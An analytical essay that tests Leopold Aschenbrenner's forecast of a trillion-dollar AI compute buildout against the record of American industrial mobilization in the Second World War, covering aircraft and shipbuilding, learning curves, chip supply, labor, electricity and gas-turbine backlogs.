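# American industrial mobilization in the Second World War as a precedent for a national AI compute buildout

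## What "Situational Awareness" argues, and the wartime effort in outline

Between 1940 and 1945 the United States went from making almost no weapons to making more than any other country in the war. Car plants made tanks and aircraft engines, new shipyards built thousands of cargo ships, and federal agencies decided which factories got steel, copper and aluminum. Historians call this industrial mobilization, in which a government directs a country's factories, workers and materials to one purpose for as long as an emergency lasts. The American case is the most famous, and people often cite it when they want the country to build something very large very quickly.

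In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the wartime precedent to artificial intelligence. He argued that the United States could build computing clusters costing a trillion dollars each by about 2030, along with the power plants to run them, and that the government would eventually lead the effort. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and by his own account he had made a leveraged bet on Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, in early 2023. The essay rests on his forecast that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and far exceed human ability by the end of the decade. He expects that progress to require enormous amounts of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models.

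### The size of the buildout

A cluster is a large number of AI chips linked to work as one machine, with its buildings and power supply. Aschenbrenner measures clusters by the power they draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. His estimates for the largest training cluster and for total AI investment follow.

| Year | Largest cluster: power | Largest cluster: cost | His comparison for that much power | All AI investment worldwide, per year | Power for all AI, as a share of US electricity production |
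|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.1 GW | billions of dollars | 100,000 homes | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 GW | tens of billions | the Hoover Dam, or a large reactor | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 GW | hundreds of billions | a small or medium-sized US state | $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | 100 GW | over $1 trillion | over 20% of US electricity production | $8 trillion | 100% |

The cluster figures come from extending the trend in compute behind the leading AI models, which had been growing about threefold a year, or tenfold every two years. Aschenbrenner starts from the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022, which he puts at roughly 10 megawatts and $500 million, and extends the trend by four tenfold steps. That multiplies the power by ten thousand, to 100 gigawatts. Running for a full year, such a cluster would use 876 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with total US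 production of about 4,250 terawatt-hours.

Multiplying the cost in the same way would give $5 trillion. He estimates closer to $1 trillion because he assumes that chips will deliver about 35 percent more computing per dollar each year. He makes no such allowance for electricity, because he expects only limited gains in computing per watt and thinks builders would use any large gain to get more computing from the same power. So the 100 GW figure, the main reason the plan sounds like a wartime undertaking, is also the most likely to be wrong if chips become more efficient or the trend slows. He calls all of these numbers rough.

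The investment column covers the whole world and rests on a separate guess, that total spending doubles every year. The last column uses American electricity only for comparison, since some of the datacenters would be abroad. Aschenbrenner does not think his main forecast depends on the trillion-dollar cluster in the bottom row. He considers it fairly likely that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough for human-level AI. The larger cluster would be for what comes afterward, or in case human-level AI turns out to be harder than he expects.

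### Where the war comes in

"Situational Awareness" uses a lot of wartime language but contains little about wartime production. The introduction predicts a "long-unseen mobilization of American industrial might" without naming the war. The chapter on clusters opens with the physicist Niels Bohr's 1944 remark to Edward Teller that making an atomic bomb had required turning the whole country into a factory. The chapter's closing pages are headed "The Clusters of Democracy".

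That heading echoes President Franklin Roosevelt, who told Americans in a radio address on December 29, 1940 that their country must become the "arsenal of democracy". The essay never uses his phrase. Roosevelt wanted to send weapons to countries already fighting, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to keep the clusters in the United States, or at least on the soil of close allies. He argues that a Middle Eastern government hosting them could seize them or help someone steal the AI models inside.

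The war does more work in a list of precedents for spending. He sets investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3 percent of US GDP, beside several earlier efforts:

- the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon program, each of which took 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak years;
- the nearly $1 trillion, in today's money, that telecom companies put into internet infrastructure from 1996 to 2001;
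- British railway investment in the 1840s, which came to some 40 percent of one year's GDP over the decade;
- American borrowing in the Second World War, at over 60 percent of GDP, or more than $17 trillion at the size of the economy in 2024.

The railway example is already a precedent for $1 trillion a year, so the comparison with the war matters mainly for the later rows of the table in "Situational Awareness". If investment in each missing odd year is double that of the year before, the forecast totals about $15 trillion from 2027 through 2030. Among the American cases on the list, only the war borrowing comes near that. But the war borrowing was one government's debt, built up over several years and backed by the power to tax, while the forecast is mostly for private investment around the world that has to earn a return.

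In its chapter on "The Project", a government-led effort to build superintelligence, "Situational Awareness" uses the war as an example of how suddenly the government can act. It predicts that the United States will seem to be asleep, as with Covid and the Second World War, until "all at once, the government shifts into gear". It expects the leading AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to appropriate "trillions for chips and power". It also argues that whoever runs The Project will have to put the economy "on wartime footing" to make hundreds of millions of AI chips.

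Aschenbrenner refers to the Manhattan Project throughout the essay, using it to argue for secrecy, a military chain of command, and taking scientists' early warnings seriously. But it is a poor guide to mass production. By his own figures it was small relative to the economy of its day, and it produced only a handful of bombs. The rest of the war effort, including the aircraft plants and shipyards, is a closer parallel for the scale of his 2030 cluster, and he hardly discusses it. He mentions that the B-29 bomber cost more than the bomb project, and he lists "WWII factories" among things that later found civilian uses. He never discusses how the factories grew or who ran the program.

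### Three claims that need separate evidence

Aschenbrenner uses historical precedent to support three claims that are easy to confuse: that the buildout is physically possible, that it is affordable, and that the political will for it can appear quickly. Each could be true without the others. A country may have the fuel and factories but no one willing to pay, or it may approve the money and then wait years for turbines.

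"Situational Awareness" relies very little on history to argue that the buildout is physically possible. It treats power as the most worrying constraint and responds mainly by calculating how many natural gas wells, rigs and gas-fired plants a 100 GW cluster would take. For chips, it compares projected demand with the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones. Calculations like these can show that no physical limit stands in the way, but not how fast an industry grows when every supplier has to expand at the same time. The wartime record could provide more evidence on that question than the paper takes from it.

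His case for affordability starts from revenue. If a third of the roughly 350 million paying users of Microsoft Office bought an AI add-on at $100 a month, sales would come to about $140 billion a year, which would already make AI one of the largest businesses of any technology company. For larger sums, he points to the tens of trillions of dollars that the world pays in white-collar wages each year, a fraction of which would cover the trillion-dollar cluster. He lists historical examples to show that investment on this scale has happened before, but they cannot establish that this investment would be profitable.

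The claim about political will relies most on precedent, and the precedents are mixed. In March 2020 Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks, but the money was for relief payments, which need no factories. The Manhattan Project was slower to start, by Aschenbrenner's own account. Albert Einstein wrote to warn Roosevelt about a bomb in 1939. The committee that followed gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 after months of waiting. When British scientists concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, their American counterparts ignored the report for months. The full-scale effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner concludes that the government acts late and clumsily but does act. Still, more than two years passed between a clear warning and serious work, which is a long time in a forecast that runs only to 2030.

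There is also a tension in "Situational Awareness" over who should do the building. In the chapter on clusters, government is the obstacle. "Situational Awareness" calls the barriers to building in the United States "entirely self-made", listing climate commitments, environmental review, utility regulation and slow permits for transmission lines, and argues that without them "America can build like none other". In the chapter on The Project, private companies cannot be trusted with the technology and the state takes charge.

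Timing removes some of the conflict between relying on unshackled business and moving to a wartime footing, because business builds now and the government steps in around 2027 or 2028, when the military stakes have become obvious. Aschenbrenner also imagines something looser than nationalization, closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he presents the government's takeover as a reluctant prediction. Some of what he calls deregulation would itself use federal power to override utility rules and open up land. But he leaves out the questions that took up most of the wartime agencies' time, which were who decides which project gets a scarce turbine or transformer, and who bears the loss if a plant is worth little after the emergency. A plan that depends on unshackled business answers both questions differently from a plan on a wartime footing.

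### The mobilization, 1938 to 1945

American rearmament began with orders from Britain and France, which started buying military aircraft from American companies in 1938 and bought far more once war broke out in September 1939. The country's own forces were tiny. In *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, Alan Gropman (1996) puts the Army of 1939 at fewer than 200,000 men and recounts that troops on maneuvers in 1939 and 1940 used broomsticks in place of rifles and trucks in place of tanks.

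In May 1940, as German forces broke through in France, Roosevelt asked for an industry able to build 50,000 planes a year, far more than the country had ever made. By the following winter, Britain had almost run out of money to pay for its orders. The Lend-Lease Act, signed on March 11, 1941, let Roosevelt supply arms without immediate payment to any country whose defense he judged vital to that of the United States. Shipments under the act came to more than $48 billion, about two-thirds of it for Britain and its empire.

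Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, and the United States entered the war. In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board, which directed war production and allocated materials. Munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944. The military canceled its remaining contracts in bulk when Japan surrendered in August 1945, and the board closed that November.

According to Gropman, real gross national product grew 52 percent between 1939 and 1944, and industrial output tripled. At the peak, the United States was making almost as many munitions as all its allies and enemies combined. It built more than 96,000 aircraft in 1944, nearly twice the rate Roosevelt had asked for four years earlier. Gropman estimates that Britain built 100,000 or so planes during the war, about a third of the American number. That implies an American total of around 300,000, of which 34,500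 went to allies. Consumer spending also rose, which happened in no other country at war.

He nevertheless rejects the word "miracle". The United States had abundant raw materials, excellent transport, a large skilled workforce, and two oceans that kept bombers away from its factories. Given those advantages, he does not find the output especially remarkable, and he argues that a better-run effort could have produced more, sooner, and perhaps shortened the war. He wrote his monograph to warn military planners against nostalgia, so he has reason to dwell on what went wrong. But the advantages he lists were real, and only some of them carry over to the present. The United States had the edge in construction in the 1940s, whereas Aschenbrenner now gives it to China, which by his account added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

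The mobilization's apparent speed depends on the starting date. Production peaked about two years after Pearl Harbor, three and a half years after Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes, and more than five years after the first British and French orders. When the United States entered the war, its aircraft companies had been expanding for years, at first largely on foreign money. Workers were also still available; Gropman notes that five million Americans remained unemployed at the end of 1941. The government built up its mobilization agencies gradually too. It set up the first agency to study mobilization in August 1939 and the last of the supervising bodies, the Office of War Mobilization, in May 1943.

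This longer chronology fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government will wake "all at once". It fits better with his other prediction, that private companies will spend heavily for several years before the state gets involved. In the aircraft industry, British and French orders similarly paid for factory space and a trained workforce that the American government later needed. If AI follows that pattern, the capacity available in an emergency will depend a good deal on what companies have already built.

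## Aircraft, ships and chips: how fast factories can grow

The American aircraft industry was still small in 1940, although British and French orders had tripled its employment since 1938. It built about 6,000 planes that year and 96,318 in 1944, sixteen times as many. The average plane also became much heavier, so output by weight in 1944 was 64 times the 1939 level. Makers of airframes (the plane without its engines) employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943. Factory space for aircraft engines grew from 1.7 million square feet to 75 million by the end of the war, and one new engine plant had more floor space than the entire prewar engine industry.

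The growth took longer than those totals suggest. Most wartime models took two to three years to go from the first design work to the fifth finished plane, and more than another year to reach the 500th. Before June 1940, engineers had already started designing nearly every type that the country would build in large numbers. The economic historian Alexander Field points out in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025) that by Pearl Harbor, factories had finished only one in twelve of the 300,000 or more aircraft built between 1940 and the end of the war, and few of the largest.

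### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, is the best-known attempt to build aircraft the way Detroit built cars. The plan dates from January 1941, when Ford executives visited Consolidated Aircraft in San Diego, which had designed the four-engine B-24 Liberator. According to Sherman and Shackman's *Willow Run's Glory Days*, Ford's manufacturing chief, Charles Sorensen, saw workers there fitting the major parts by hand, so that each plane differed from the next, and doing the final assembly outdoors. Consolidated was aiming for one plane a day. That night in his hotel room, Sorensen sketched a plant to build one an hour, which he thought would take 100,000 workers and $200 million.

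Ford broke ground on April 18, 1941, and crews poured the last concrete for the airfield on December 4, three days before Pearl Harbor. Equipping the plant was slower. Complete drawings existed for only about 80 percent of the B-24, and many contradicted each other, so Ford replaced the original 7,500 with more than 20,000. Nine hundred people worked around the clock to design the tooling. Production required more than 30,000 dies, the shaped blocks that stamp sheet metal into parts, about as many as for eight or nine new car models. Some of this work simplified the plane. For example, Ford used three castings for a landing-gear pivot that Consolidated had made from many pieces of steel, with nearly a hundred welds that each needed an X-ray.

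Mass production of this kind depends on a fixed design, but the B-24's design kept changing. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame* reports that the Army issued eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, before the plant had built any bombers. Each change required new tools and a rearranged line, and more changes followed after production began. Factories across the industry compromised by finishing standard planes and then flying them to separate modification centers for the latest changes. This kept the lines moving but wasted a great deal of labor. In one case, workers spent 8,000 hours altering a plane that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

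Ford had also assumed that its workers would commute from Detroit, 27 miles away, but fuel and rubber rationing made that impractical. In *Overcoming Fear*, Majerczyk describes a growing camp of tents and trailers outside the plant and blames the poor housing for high absenteeism. Officials in one nearby township fought a plan for permanent homes because they feared that 40,000 union members would vote as a bloc. The government put up temporary housing instead, but the first buildings didn't open until early 1943.

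Willow Run delivered 56 planes in 1942, most of them assembled at other companies' plants. It built 31 in January 1943 and 190 that June. In the spring of 1944 it built 453 in 468 working hours, or about one an hour. Sherman and Shackman date this to March, and The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum history, dates it to April. Majerczyk puts the hourly rate a few months later, after D-Day. All of these dates are more than three years after Sorensen's sketch. By then the Air Forces increasingly wanted the larger B-29, and around September the government cut its B-24 orders sharply.

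Ford's plant did become efficient. It employed about 42,000 people at its peak, less than half Sorensen's estimate, and the price of a B-24 fell from $238,000 in 1942 to $137,000 in 1944. But several established aircraft companies reached volume production sooner by expanding and improving methods they already knew. Ford's approach worked only after a long delay, which is a serious drawback in an emergency.

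### Converted plants, new plants and machine tools

Car factories contributed more to some kinds of weapons production than others, although accounts of the war often give the impression that they simply switched to weapons. Explosives and ammunition came mostly from new plants, because few civilian factories did anything similar. According to Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, the Army had started 22 such plants by the end of 1940 and eventually built more than 60, some of them run by firms such as Quaker Oats and Procter & Gamble. Shell-loading plants took nine months to build on average. By Pearl Harbor the War Department had finished 57 percent of its new plant construction, while civilian car production continued until February 1942. Conversion then mattered a great deal for some goods. For example, car companies made almost 90 percent of the bombs that American aircraft dropped.

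The car industry made about 56 percent of the more than 800,000 wartime aircraft engines, but a much smaller share of finished planes. Ford assembled about 6,800 bombers and General Motors more than 12,000 Navy fighters and torpedo bombers, together roughly 6 percent of the national total. Established aircraft companies assembled most of the rest, largely in new, government-owned plants. Subcontractors and licensees, many of them new to aviation, supplied about half of the wartime output by weight, up from a tenth in 1940.

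When car companies took on war work, much of their equipment was useless for it. Ford's existing tools met only about 10 percent of its needs when it began making Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines at its Rouge complex. Its engineers, managers and suppliers adapted to the new work more easily than its machinery did.

This is why machine tools (the lathes, presses and milling machines that cut and shape metal) held up production so early. New and converted plants needed them at the same time, and their makers needed more of them to expand. Field notes that the government was already rationing machine tools in December 1941, when Americans still faced almost no other rationing. Once the plants had their tools, the worst shortages were of materials, and later of workers.

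### How much came from practice

Factories also grew more productive as they built more. A learning curve describes the fall in labor per unit as the total number built rises:

hours for unit x = a·x^(−b)

Here a is the hours the first unit takes, and b sets how much the hours per unit fall with each doubling of total output. If they fall by 20 percent, b is about 0.32. The second unit then takes 80 percent of the original hours, the fourth takes 64 percent, and the 256th, after eight doublings, takes about 17 percent.

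The standard example is the Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel. American yards built more than 2,700 of them to essentially one design. Allan Searle studied the yards' records in 1945 and found savings of 12 to 24 percent per doubling. The table shows how much that range matters.

| Ship number | Hours left at 12% saving per doubling | At 20% | At 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
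| 16 | 60% | 41% | 33% |
| 64 | 46% | 26% | 19% |
| 256 | 36% | 17% | 11% |

More than a dozen yards shared the work, so the average yard never reached its 256th ship. Most of the reduction in hours comes early anyway. If hours per ship fall 20 percent with each doubling of a yard's cumulative output, a yard that had built 256 ships would have to build another 256 to cut them from 17 percent of the original level to 13 percent. The first ships were also easy to improve on, since many yards and crews were new.

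A learning curve can fit the data even if practice did not cause the savings. In 2001 the economist Peter Thompson re-examined the Liberty ship case and attributed part of the apparent learning to equipment the yards had added during production, and part to lower quality. Earlier studies had largely credited experience. A planner who relied on their estimates would expect too much from repetition alone and might budget too little for machinery.

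A second problem is that the military tended to send orders to the plants it expected to perform best, so high output may have followed from good productivity instead of causing it. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, tried to separate the two using monthly reports from 61 aircraft plants, which recorded the labor hours in the last plane delivered each month. He measured demand on a given production line by the output of the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers or fighters, at every other plant in the country. That output depended mainly on military strategy and had little to do with how well any one plant was run.

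Ilzetzki found that each additional 1 percent of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent in the average plant, after allowing for machines running longer hours. In plants already working close to capacity, productivity grew 60 to 100 percent more over the following year than in plants with slack. The busy plants moved more work to outside suppliers and were better at limiting absenteeism, and there is some evidence that they adopted assembly-line methods more quickly. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Ilzetzki 2024) reaches the same main conclusion.

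Field's findings seem to point the other way. He estimates total factor productivity, the output manufacturing got from a given combination of labor and capital, by subtracting the growth of labor (weighted 0.7) and capital (weighted 0.3) from the growth of output. By this measure, productivity rose about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. For the war years alone, 1941 to 1945, *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) gives a drop of 5.1 percent a year, or nearly a fifth in total. Field blames sudden changes in what factories made, shortages, and firms that hoarded materials.

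The two results are compatible because Ilzetzki measures how plants improved while they made a particular plane, while Field measures the whole sector, including the losses each time it switched products. A factory can build each B-24 for less than the last, then retool for the B-29 and start again at a much higher cost. Field's wartime figures are less reliable than his comparison of 1941 with 1948. The planes sold only to the government, at prices no market had tested, so there is no good way to say how many B-24s a B-29 was worth. But his broader explanation fits what happened at Willow Run, which reached its highest production rate only months before the military wanted a different bomber.

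Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, concludes that if the wartime buildup came from hard work and a lot of money rather than a miracle, a country could do something like it again. He has renewable energy in mind, but the argument would also apply to datacenters. It supports the idea that a very large buildout is possible, but gives no reason to expect it to be efficient or quick.

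### Diverting wafers instead of converting factories

Aschenbrenner expected chips to be a smaller problem than power. He estimated that in 2024 AI chips took up less than 10 percent of TSMC's leading-edge production, while phones took close to half. He calculated that TSMC's entire leading-edge output for one year could already supply the trillion-dollar cluster.

The AI industry can skip some of the painful conversion of the 1940s. A production line that makes phone processors can make AI processors with a different set of patterns, whereas Ford had to replace most of its tools to make aircraft engines. But the capacity available to convert is limited. If AI chips started with 10 percent of wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, and took over all the wafers used for phones, their output would rise about sixfold. Aschenbrenner forecasts that AI investment will double every year.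 If demand for wafers kept pace, that increase would meet it for about two and a half years from mid-2024, or until roughly now. Further growth would have to come from more efficient chips, other customers' wafers or new factories.

He did expect new factories to be needed. TSMC's revenue had roughly doubled in five years, and he thought the company would have to grow at least twice as fast. A large new TSMC plant cost around $20 billion and could start 100,000 wafers a month. He thought TSMC would need dozens of them by the end of the decade, and that the total cost, including memory, packaging and networking, could pass $1 trillion. His main worry was that TSMC would not try to expand that fast, since it then expected AI demand to grow by "only" 50 percent a year.

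Chip factories take much longer to build than the Army's shell-loading plants did. TSMC broke ground on Fab 18 in southern Taiwan in January 2018 and began volume production there in the first half of 2020, a little over two years later. Its first Arizona factory took about three and a half years, from April 2021 to the last quarter of 2024. At the Arizona pace, a factory started today would begin volume production in mid-2030. Aschenbrenner would prefer to have more of the chip factories built in allied countries such as Japan and South Korea, where he thinks construction works better.

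Packaging and memory are harder to divert because the AI versions are more specialized. Advanced packaging joins processor chips and high-bandwidth memory in one unit. This memory consists of stacked chips, nearly all made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In 2024 Aschenbrenner called both packaging and memory key bottlenecks, but he thought they would be comparatively easy to expand and pointed to the new packaging plants TSMC was already building. More than two years later the shortages remain. "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030" (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook lists both among the limits on datacenter growth. Some diversion is still happening, as in December 2025, when Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers,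 mainly for AI. Micron was responding to demand, whereas the government had to order carmakers to stop making cars in 1942.

The nearest equivalent to the machine-tool shortage is the limited supply of lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. The wartime government could bring more manufacturers into toolmaking, but no other company is close to making these machines. New factories for these chips can therefore open only as fast as ASML and its suppliers can equip them.

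### Workers

Rockoff cites figures showing that American unemployment fell from 10.9 percent in May 1940 to 1.5 percent in August 1945. Historians disagree about how many workers were still idle when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, partly because they differ on whether to count people in federal work-relief jobs as unemployed. Gropman puts the number of unemployed at five million at the end of 1941, while Ilzetzki considers the economy close to full employment by then. Either way, the first year and a half of expansion drew on people who badly needed work, as well as on idle factories. Hacker notes that the Depression had cut manufacturing output by a third and that much of the unused capacity could still be revived.

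When aircraft companies ran short of experienced men, they divided assembly into simple steps, redesigned tools such as rivet guns so that one person could handle them, and trained recruits in classrooms at the plant. Women came to make up about 40 percent of the industry's workforce.

Datacenters and chip factories need large numbers of electricians, pipefitters and equipment installers, whom other builders also want. In July 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory because it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it arranged to send technicians from Taiwan. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians. An apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who starts in early 2027 will qualify in 2031 or 2032. Builders can pay more to attract electricians from other projects, but those projects then slow down. They can also order ready-made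 electrical rooms from factories, where the work divides into simpler steps, much as it did in the aircraft plants.

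## Electricity: wartime power supply and power for datacenters

American utilities generated about 142 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 1940 and 228 TWh in 1944, a rise of 61 percent. Their generating capacity grew only 23 percent over the same years, from 39.9 to 49.2 GW. Factories and mines with their own generators produced another 38 TWh in 1940 and 51 TWh in 1944. Carter's *Index of industrial production-all utilities* gives a smaller increase of 50 percent for electric and gas utilities combined.

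Output grew so much faster than capacity because the plants ran harder. The relation is:

output = capacity × 8,760 hours × capacity factor

The capacity factor is the plants' actual annual output divided by what they would produce at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year.

| Utilities | 1940 | 1944 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 39.9 GW | 49.2 GW | +23% |
| Output at full power all year | 350 TWh | 431 TWh | +23% |
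| Actual output | 142 TWh | 228 TWh | +61% |
| Capacity factor | 41% | 53% | +30% |

If the power plants of 1944 had run only as hard as those of 1940, they would have produced about 175 TWh. Running them harder added another 53 TWh, roughly three-fifths of the increase in output since 1940.

Utilities build enough plants to cover the busiest hour of the year, so much of their equipment sits idle at other times. War factories used this idle capacity by working night shifts. In 1941 the industry still had more than 9 GW in reserve. From February 1942 the country stayed on daylight saving time all year, partly to reduce the evening peak. Utilities also linked their lines so that each could draw on its neighbors' spare plants. In December 1941, eleven companies in the south-central states pooled their power to supply an aluminum plant in Arkansas. Their association, the Southwest Power Pool,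 still runs the regional grid.

New plants were harder to get. Utilities planned to add about 3.1 GW in 1941 but added only 2.5 GW, because materials were short and turbine makers were busy with other orders. Kroneberg, writing in a Caltech magazine near the end of the war, described the same scarcity of generators, transformers and wire in Arizona, California and Nevada. He estimated that generation in those states had risen from 14.4 TWh in 1941 to about 23 TWh in 1944. In late 1942 the War Production Board halted many power projects because ships and munitions plants needed the same steel, copper and turbines. The board was counting on existing plants to meet demand, and they mostly did. Its February 1945 ban on most lit signs and shop windows was meant mainly to save coal.

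### Dams, aluminum and the atomic plants

Some of the most important new capacity came from dams that the federal government had started during the Depression. Bonneville Dam, on the Columbia River, began generating in 1938. Work on Grand Coulee, farther upstream, started in 1933, and the dam first produced power in 1941. Critics had doubted that anyone would buy so much electricity in a thinly populated region.

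Aluminum smelters were the main customers. They used about 10 kilowatt-hours for each pound of metal, and national output rose from about 206,000 tons in 1940 to 920,000 in 1943, mostly for aircraft. At that rate, smelting used about 18 TWh in 1943, equal to 8 percent of utility generation. The Army also chose Hanford, on the Columbia, for its plutonium reactors partly because of the river's power supply, and it built its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power agency, could supply them. Oak Ridge used about 1 percent of the country's electricity at its peak, far less than the one-seventh often given in popular accounts.

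The Tennessee Valley Authority could build quickly during the war because it had been building dams since 1933. It finished Douglas Dam in just over a year, reusing much of the design of its Cherokee Dam. Grand Coulee got two generators intended for Shasta Dam in California, which was not ready for them. These shortcuts depended on experienced crews, finished designs and equipment already on order.

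### Running today's grid harder

Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster would use 876 TWh a year, which would require US electricity output to rise by about a fifth. The percentage increase would be a third of the wartime one, but the absolute increase would be ten times as large. The starting point is also worse in one respect, because utilities and their suppliers had little recent practice at expanding. Aschenbrenner notes that US generation barely grew 5 percent in the decade before he wrote, whereas utility output grew by more than half during the 1930s, despite the Depression.

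American power plants use about the same share of their capacity today as they did in 1940. In 2023 the country had roughly 1,200 GW of capacity and used around 40 percent of it on average. But many of these plants are wind and solar farms, which cannot produce more on request. Gas and coal plants could supply most of the additional power, but they have little spare capacity on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings.

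In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University (2025) estimated how much new demand the grid could take if the new customers cut back when demand peaks. Using hourly records from 22 regional systems that cover about 95 percent of US peak demand, they calculated the largest load each system could add without exceeding its existing seasonal peaks, assuming the load was constant except for brief cuts. The systems could take 76 GW if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly electricity, 98 GW at 0.5 percent, and 126 GW at 1 percent. At 0.25 percent, the cuts averaged less than two hours each, and most were partial.

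Accepting these cuts costs a datacenter much less than waiting for a connection. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that an AI cloud can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Losing 0.25 percent of that costs $25 million to $30 million, while a six-month wait costs $5 billion or more. A company might also run batteries or generators during the cuts and lose no computing.

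In the 98 GW case, the grid would supply about 854 TWh a year, almost as much as Aschenbrenner's largest cluster would use. Norris and colleagues checked only whether enough power plants exist, not whether the power lines could carry the electricity. They also assumed the load was spread across the country. A single 100 GW site would need new lines and plants however much its owner agreed to cut its power use at times, so flexibility helps much more with many datacenters of about a gigawatt each.

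### The gas calculation

Aschenbrenner proposes building new gas plants in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The Marcellus and Utica shale around Pennsylvania was producing about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. He estimates that this would run just under 150 GW of simple generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to make more electricity. He estimates that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, each producing 0.01 billion cubic feet a day. Forty rigs, each drilling three wells a month, could drill them in ten months.

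His estimate of 1,200 wells is somewhat low. They would supply 12 billion cubic feet of gas a day, but the cluster would need about 18.5 billion at the 0.13 kilowatt-hours per cubic foot that he gives in a footnote. That means roughly 1,850 wells, or 15 months of drilling. He also writes that one rig could replace the gas as it ran out, but by his own figures for the life of a well, it would take between six and nine. The country has enough gas, and neither correction weakens his argument much, because the region had about 80 rigs at work as recently as 2019.

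The plants are a bigger problem. *Situational Awareness* puts their cost at under $1,000 per kilowatt, or about $100 billion for 100 GW, and says that builders can finish a combined-cycle plant in about two years. That price was normal at the time, and even in April 2025 the government's energy outlook listed such plants at $824 to $875 per kilowatt, according to the Institute for Energy Research.

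Real projects soon cost much more. GridLab's *New Report Finds Rising Cost of New Gas Plants Outpacing Planning Assumptions* (2025) gives $1,116 to $1,427 per kilowatt for combined-cycle plants due in 2026 and 2027, and $2,000 for more recent projects. EnergyNow (2026) reports a BloombergNEF average of $2,157 for 2025. IEEFA's *The Misguided Stampede To Build Gas Power Plants* (2026) puts the newest proposals at $2,500 or more by April 2026, generally excluding financing and pipelines. IEEFA and GridLab both favor cleaner power, but BloombergNEF's figures rise similarly.

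At $2,500 per kilowatt, 100 GW of plants would cost $250 billion. Craighill (2026) argues in *Why the true cost of new gas plants is much higher* that pipelines, fuel and storage can add about 30 percent. Even so, the extra $150 billion for the plants alone is only 15 percent of the price of a trillion-dollar cluster, and a company in a hurry might well pay it.

Buyers cannot get a gas turbine quickly even by paying more. GE Vernova, one of the three big makers, had 122 GW of gas equipment under contract in October 2026, counting deposits for future production slots, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). It had shipped 5 GW in the previous quarter. At that pace it would need about six years to fill its orders, and it was already selling slots for 2032. In July it had been taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog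 climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW in August and lead times of three years or more.

Aschenbrenner's two years may still be about right for construction once the main equipment arrives, but a developer who orders now must also wait for a turbine. Latitude Media's *Gas turbine prices are up and aren't going down anytime soon* reports that new combined-cycle plants will often not come online until 2030 or 2031. A developer planning a 2030 cluster would need to have placed most of the orders already. Developers have scheduled 68 GW of new fossil-fuel plants nationwide for 2026 through 2030, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Developers Expand Fossil Power Plans Despite Wind, Solar Cost Edge* (2026). That is up from 47 GW at the end of 2025, but it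 would not supply even one 100 GW cluster. Proposals are much larger, with 378 GW of gas capacity in some stage of development according to Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*.

*Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that money could shorten the queue for gas turbines. It puts power generation at about 7 percent of a datacenter's cost. If AI companies offered $200 billion for 100 GW of turbines instead of $100 billion, the extra money would cover 20 years of the big makers' capital spending at current rates. Buyers have begun to pay more. GE Vernova expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. The big makers are expanding, and *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel 2026) reports that Ansaldo, an Italian supplier, is competing with them again in the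 United States. So far, orders have grown faster than production. Higher prices may well lead to many more turbines in the early 2030s, but that is too late for Aschenbrenner's timetable.

### Putting one project first

The US government could also move its own project to the front of the queue by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives federal orders priority. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a national project could assemble computing power equal to 27 million Nvidia H100 chips this way by the end of 2027. It would draw 7.4 GW.

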